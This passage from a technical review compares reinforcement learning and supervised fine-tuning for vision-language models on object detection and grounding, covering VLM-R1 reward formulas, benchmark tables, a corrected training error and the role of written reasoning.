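Every extra box increases m, so it raises the reward only if it adds an IoU of more than half the current reward to S. Unlike odLength, the formula penalizes false boxes even when the total number of boxes doesn't exceed the true count. For example, if the model has found three of five dogs perfectly, its reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and two false boxes lower it to 6/10, or 0.6.

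However, the pairing isn't one-to-one, so one large box can be the best match for two neighboring objects and get credit for both, although the credit is small if the fit is poor.

The table applies the formulas to the image with a dog and a frisbee, assuming that every correct box is perfect and that unmatched boxes score 0. For HOI-R1, each object stands for a person-object pair.

| Reward | Both found, 8 invented boxes | Only the dog found |
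|---|---|---|
| Plain mAP | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| odLength | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| weighted_sum, completeness only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Perception-R1, location only | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| HOI-R1, label scores | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| HOI-R1, IoU score | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Rex-Omni's surplus boxes came from SFT, and reinforcement learning removed them. The model first trained on 22 million labeled images with SFT, then on 66,000 examples with GRPO. During SFT, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, and the labels fix the number of boxes, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes or decide when to stop. When the SFT model had to write whole lists on its own, it sometimes repeated the same coordinates over and over.

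To measure the effect, the team deleted long runs of repeated predictions and scored the models again. On VisDrone, a set of aerial traffic images full of small objects, this removed 15.3% of the SFT model's predictions and raised its F1 from 55.6 to 62.3. It removed only 0.1% of the GRPO model's predictions and raised its F1 from 61.6 to 62.1. The two models then scored about the same, so nearly all of GRPO's gain on VisDrone came from ending the repetition. On COCO, where duplicates were rarer, the same filtering narrowed GRPO's lead from 3.8 points to 2.5.

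## Does reinforcement learning generalize better than supervised fine-tuning here?

Shen and colleagues conclude that their results support the claim by Chu and colleagues (2025) that "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" (RL is reinforcement learning). Chu and colleagues compared the two methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), they found that SFT tended to memorize the training data and struggled with unfamiliar cases, while RL generalized better. In VLM-R1's main experiments, RL beat SFT on both REC and detection. But the size of its lead depends heavily on the setup, and SFT did better in one of the lab's own comparisons.

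### The REC result and its correction

At launch, Om AI Lab claimed in *Introducing VLM-R1!* that GRPO "generalizes better than SFT", with RefGTA as the out-of-domain test. In the first version of the repository, the lab added that SFT's performance on out-of-domain data "deteriorates significantly" as training goes on, while RL's improves steadily.

The SFT runs behind that claim were faulty. They "used a mismatch pixel config", according to a note in *VLM-R1-Qwen2.5VL-3B-OVD-0321*, the page where omlab released its detection model. The note doesn't explain the mismatch, but such settings usually limit the size of the image the model receives. Qwen2.5-VL writes its boxes in pixels, so the labels must match the size of that image. If a program shrinks an image from 1,000 pixels wide to 500 but doesn't adjust the label, a box that should start at pixel 200 is labeled as starting at 400. Such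 errors could make SFT look bad for reasons unrelated to memorization.

The lab re-ran the study with the correct setting and softened its claim to "deteriorates slightly". It also replaced RefGTA with LISA-Grounding, so the new results don't show how much of the original gap came from the error. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes in the new study, from single runs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

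| Test | Untrained | SFT, 600 steps | RL, 100 steps | RL, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.55 |
| RefCOCO+ | 81.95 | 82.25 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.05 | 85.95 | 85.95 | 87.1 |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.51 | 54.82 | 61.82 | 63.14 |

SFT lost less than 2 points on LISA-Grounding, so RL's lead of 8.3 points comes mostly from its own gain. Most of that gain came in the first 100 steps, when accuracy on the RefCOCO family had barely changed. Written thinking is therefore a more likely explanation for the early jump than better box-drawing, especially since LISA-Grounding phrases require reasoning. The RL prompt includes an instruction to think first, whereas RefCOCO's labels contain no reasoning for SFT to imitate. The first repository also evaluated the two kinds of model with separate scripts. Shen and colleagues report only one score for the untrained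 model, so readers can't tell how much the thinking prompt alone would have raised it.

### A smaller gap in an independent test

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 RefCOCO examples, after a short warm-up in which they gave every model supervised training on 400 other examples. They tested out-of-domain performance on a version of LISA with boxes, as in VLM-R1, and on Ref-L4, another set of referring expressions, from which they removed all COCO images.

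| Training | LISA, 3B | LISA, 7B | Ref-L4, 3B | Ref-L4, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 64.84 | 68.70 | 73.45 | 69.25 |
| SFT | 63.87 | 69.60 | 73.26 | 72.15 |
| SFT without hard examples | 64.90 | 70.51 | 73.85 | 73.40 |
| GRPO | 65.86 | 71.29 | 74.54 | 71.60 |

GRPO beat SFT on LISA by 2.0 points with the smaller model and 1.7 with the larger one, but the larger model did slightly better with SFT on Ref-L4. The 3B model also scored 64.84 after the warm-up alone, higher than VLM-R1's final 63.14. The studies' setups differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but VLM-R1's starting score of 56.51 may partly reflect its prompt or image settings.

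Lu and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the examples it learns from. GRPO learns from a question only when the model's answers to it earn different rewards, so it skips questions that the model always gets wrong. SFT learns from every example, and the hard ones change the model most. When the team trained the 3B model only on hard examples, its LISA score fell by 3.5 points, while training only on easy or medium ones barely changed the score.

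Removing the hard examples from the SFT training data closed about half the gap to GRPO on LISA. On RefCOCO, this filtered SFT took less than a third as long as GRPO, including the time to identify the hard examples. Lu and colleagues conclude that filtered SFT generalizes better than RL, but they base this on an average that includes image classification, and GRPO still did better on LISA.

Their explanation only partly fits VLM-R1, because its reward for REC is the IoU itself. Eight boxes that all count as correct can still earn different rewards, and so can eight wrong boxes that partly overlap the object. GRPO skips a hard example only if every box misses the object completely.

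### In detection, much of the lead comes from smaller losses

For detection, Shen and colleagues trained the 3B model on D³, once with SFT and once with RL using the odLength reward. On COCO_filtered, mAP rose from 14.2 to 18.5 with SFT and to 21.1 with RL. Recall rose from 33.79 to 39.4 with SFT and to 43.84 with RL. The SFT model's precision was 53.15. Two different precision figures have been published for the RL model, so its lead is either 14 points or 4, depending on which is right.

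The OVDEval scores show where each method helped:

| OVDEval category | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 13.2 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| Logo | 26.5 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| Landmark | 21.3 | 50.7 | 47.9 |
| Color | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Material | 11.6 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Position | 47.9 | 33.7 | 42.9 |
| Relationship | 13.1 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Negation | 38.7 | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| Overall | 25.46 | 26.50 | 31.01 |

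Shen and colleagues point to position (+9.2 points), relationships (+8.4) and negation (+3.3) as RL's most notable improvements, measured against SFT. Compared with the untrained model, the RL model scored 5 points lower on position and 1 point lower on negation, and improved only on relationships.

For these models, the overall score is the mean of five numbers: the average for proper names (celebrities, logos and landmarks), the average for attributes (color and material), and the scores for position, relationships and negation. RL raised the overall score by 5.55 points, 5.1 of which came from proper names. SFT gained almost as much from proper names, so they account for only 0.1 of RL's 4.5-point lead over SFT. About 2.7 points of that lead come from position, negation and material, where both methods lowered the model's scores, but RL lowered them less. Relationships account for another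 1.7 points.

A model that loses fewer of its old skills is still more useful on unfamiliar tasks, but the smaller loss is weaker evidence that RL taught it principles of detection that carry over to new cases.

The technical report states that RL outperforms SFT in "7 out of 9" categories, but its table shows RL ahead in 6 of 8. Both counts could be right if RL also won in the ninth category, general object detection, which the table omits.

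Om AI Lab's blog post and the technical report also disagree about OmDet, a specialist detector. The blog post gives it 41.98 for color and 11.4 for relationships, and concludes that VLM-R1 is much better at relationships. The report gives it 22.9 for color and 41.98 for relationships. The report's figures are consistent with OmDet's overall score of 25.86, and 11.4 is OmDet's average for proper names, so the blog post probably took numbers from the wrong columns. If so, OmDet's score for relationships is about twice the RL model's 21.5.

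### Model size and training data

Shen and colleagues also trained larger models with RL, but they report no SFT results for them. The scores below therefore show whether RL helps larger models, without showing whether it beats SFT:

| Model | COCO_filtered mAP | OVDEval | Position | Relationship | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 14.2 → 21.1 | 25.46 → 31.01 | 47.9 → 42.9 | 13.1 → 21.5 | 38.7 → 37.7 |
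| 7B | 14.4 → 21.9 | 29.08 → 32.42 | 40.5 → 39.4 | 16.2 → 20.1 | 39.0 → 43.1 |
| 32B | 18.6 → 23.0 | 32.79 → 36.79 | 41.7 → 44.5 | 20.6 → 27.0 | 47.0 → 51.7 |

The 32B model improved in all eight OVDEval categories, and proper names account for only 0.3 of its 4-point overall gain. This is better evidence of broad improvement than the 3B result. Shen and colleagues suggest that RL mainly strengthens correct reasoning a model can already do, so RL has more to strengthen in a larger model.

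The choice of training data mattered at least as much as size. When the lab trained the 3B model with RL on COCO instead of D³, its mAP on COCO_filtered fell from 14.2 to 12.6 and its precision from 56.06 to 48.43, even though the test images also came from COCO. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that COCO's one-word labels are too simple to encourage reasoning, while D³'s full descriptions require it. The two datasets differ in other ways too, and no run isolates the effect of richer descriptions.

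*Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* reports other experiments with training data. Training only on small objects gave a precision of 71.39 and a recall of 43.36, compared with 55.02 and 49.46 for ordinary images with a single box. In a separate comparison, training on detection alone gave an mAP of 23.8, almost the same as the untrained 3B model's score of about 23.7. Adding questions where the model had to identify the object in a given box lowered the mAP to 21.7.

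The smaller model was also sensitive to the exact text of the prompt. When a space was missing between two sentences, its accuracy reward rose at about step 125 instead of step 65, although it eventually reached the same level. The 7B model was much less sensitive.

### Comparisons in which SFT won

The same post contains a direct comparison that SFT won. The lab trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on COCO with each method, using plain mAP as the RL reward:

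| Model | RefCOCO | RefGTA | COCO_filtered mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.73 | 71.8 | 23.7 |
| RL | 73.87 | 67.4 | 23.5 |
| SFT | 83.20 | 70.4 | 25.5 |

RefCOCO's images come from COCO, so SFT's gain of more than 9 points on it isn't clear evidence of generalization. RefGTA is a better out-of-domain test, and both methods made the model worse on it, RL by 4.4 points and SFT by 1.4. The lab describes this as "basic" RL, without the later changes to the reward and the KL penalty, so the result shows that RL with a flawed reward can generalize worse than SFT. SFT also gained 1.8 points of mAP in this comparison, which conflicts with the lab's statement elsewhere that training on COCO didn't improve the model with either method.

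Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, found a similar pattern on computer screenshots. Their task was to find the button or other element that an instruction describes. On ScreenSpot, a benchmark for this, Qwen2.5-VL scored 72.6% untrained, 82.6% after SFT and 79.2% after a standard form of RL. The team then changed the RL setup step by step:

| RL setup | Accuracy on ScreenSpot |
|---|---|
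| Standard | 79.2 |
| + partial credit for format | 79.9 |
| + reward equal to the IoU, instead of 1 for any IoU above 0.5 | 81.6 |
| Point instead of box, with reward 1 if it lands on the element | 83.4 |
| + much weaker KL penalty | 85.6 |
| + KL penalty that grows with the reward | 87.4 |

RL overtook SFT only when the model began to predict a point, which is what the benchmark scores. Kang and colleagues made these changes to RL alone, so the final comparison is between carefully tuned RL and untuned SFT. Sampling eight answers per question instead of six lowered the final score to 83.9%, a drop about as large as the original difference between SFT and RL.

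RL did better than SFT in the tests by Yu and colleagues, and its advantage was much larger for detection than for finding a single object. On RefCOCO, their 2-billion-parameter model scored 89.1 with RL and 88.2 with SFT. (They write that RL trails SFT on this kind of task, but in their table it leads on all three RefCOCO datasets.) For detection on COCO, a 3-billion-parameter model scored an AP of 31.9 with RL and 25.9 with SFT. They attribute the larger gain to the many objects and categories in detection, which give the model more to explore. In detection, RL can also score the whole list of boxes, whereas SFT trains the model to copy one particular list token by token.

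RL may also have an advantage when data is scarce. In the November 2026 extension of *Visual-RFT*, Liu and colleagues trained models to classify images from one example per category. Accuracy rose by 24.3 points with RL and fell by 4.3 with SFT. Liu's group used Qwen2-VL, which predates VLM-R1's models, for its perception tests, and Lu and colleagues used the same Qwen2.5-VL models as VLM-R1 for their grounding tests, so these results don't show whether the gap persists in models newer than Qwen2.5-VL.

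### Is reasoning the cause?

Shen and colleagues attribute much of RL's advantage to reasoning. Their main example is the "OD aha moment" (OD stands for object detection). In the tennis example, the model first writes that the scene is about tennis and that the swan, apple, mask, volleyball and yoga pose aren't there. It then writes boxes for the player and the racket. They call this two-step approach spontaneous. The prompt asks the model to think, but doesn't tell it to rule out absent objects first.

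The example shows that the model can write a sensible plan, but it doesn't show that the plan improved its boxes. The odLength reward penalizes boxes for absent objects whether or not the model discusses those objects, so the model could have learned to omit the boxes without written reasoning. The lab's other runs offer some support for this. With the cosine reward, the thinking sometimes shrank to "4" or "image.", yet that model had the best mAP in the comparison. The lab also found that repeated training runs could settle on different styles of thinking.

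Yu and colleagues tested the question directly by training with and without a thinking step. Thinking lowered the scores on all the tasks:

| Task | RL with thinking | RL without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 75.1 | 89.1 |
| RefCOCO+ | 67.9 | 81.7 |
| RefCOCOg | 71.3 | 85.7 |
| Reading a page of text | 77.3 | 95.7 |
| Counting objects | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| Detection on COCO | 25.7 | 28.1 |

On RefCOCO, the model that wrote out its reasoning before answering scored well below the untrained model's 86.8. Such a large loss isn't inevitable, since VLM-R1's REC model also reasons first and improved on RefCOCO. But the results show that RL can improve box-drawing without written reasoning.

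Work on screenshots suggests the same. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) reports that explicit reasoning made predicted coordinates less accurate in experiments with both GUI-G² and InfiGUI-G1. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) found that reasoning could mislead models when the instruction named the target directly, but that it helped two of the three models when the instruction described the target by its position relative to something else.

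*GUI-Libra* (2026) suggests that RL can remove the accuracy lost by reasoning before answering. Before RL, its 3B model found 76.2% of targets when it reasoned first and 81.0% when it answered directly. After RL, it found 83.4% and 83.2%. The 7B model went from 83.4% with reasoning and 86.8% without to 89.3% and 88.5%. Reasoning helped more with whole tasks on a phone, where the 3B model succeeded 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for a version trained and run without reasoning.

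Tests on newer models also suggest that the benefit depends on the task. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) compared nine models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, on spatial questions about video with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average for questions about the current view and raised it by 3.9 points for questions that required combining several frames. The benchmark doesn't test box prediction, but the pattern fits VLM-R1's results, where RL's largest REC gain was on the dataset that requires reasoning.

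RL may also change how a model uses an image. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to play three simple games and search for objects in a 3D environment. They then asked it basic questions about the images, such as how many holes it could see. RL improved these answers by up to about 11 points, but SFT on expert play didn't.

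To find out what had changed, the team trained small classifiers to predict the correct answers from the model's internal states. In one game, classifiers using the output of the vision encoder, the part that processes the image, stayed between 66% and 69% accurate as the model trained. The accuracy of those using a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The language model also paid slightly more attention to the image after training, and forcing the untrained model to do the same recovered part of the gain. Nobody has run this test on VLM-R1, but the results suggest one way RL could improve perception without relying on what the model writes in its thinking.
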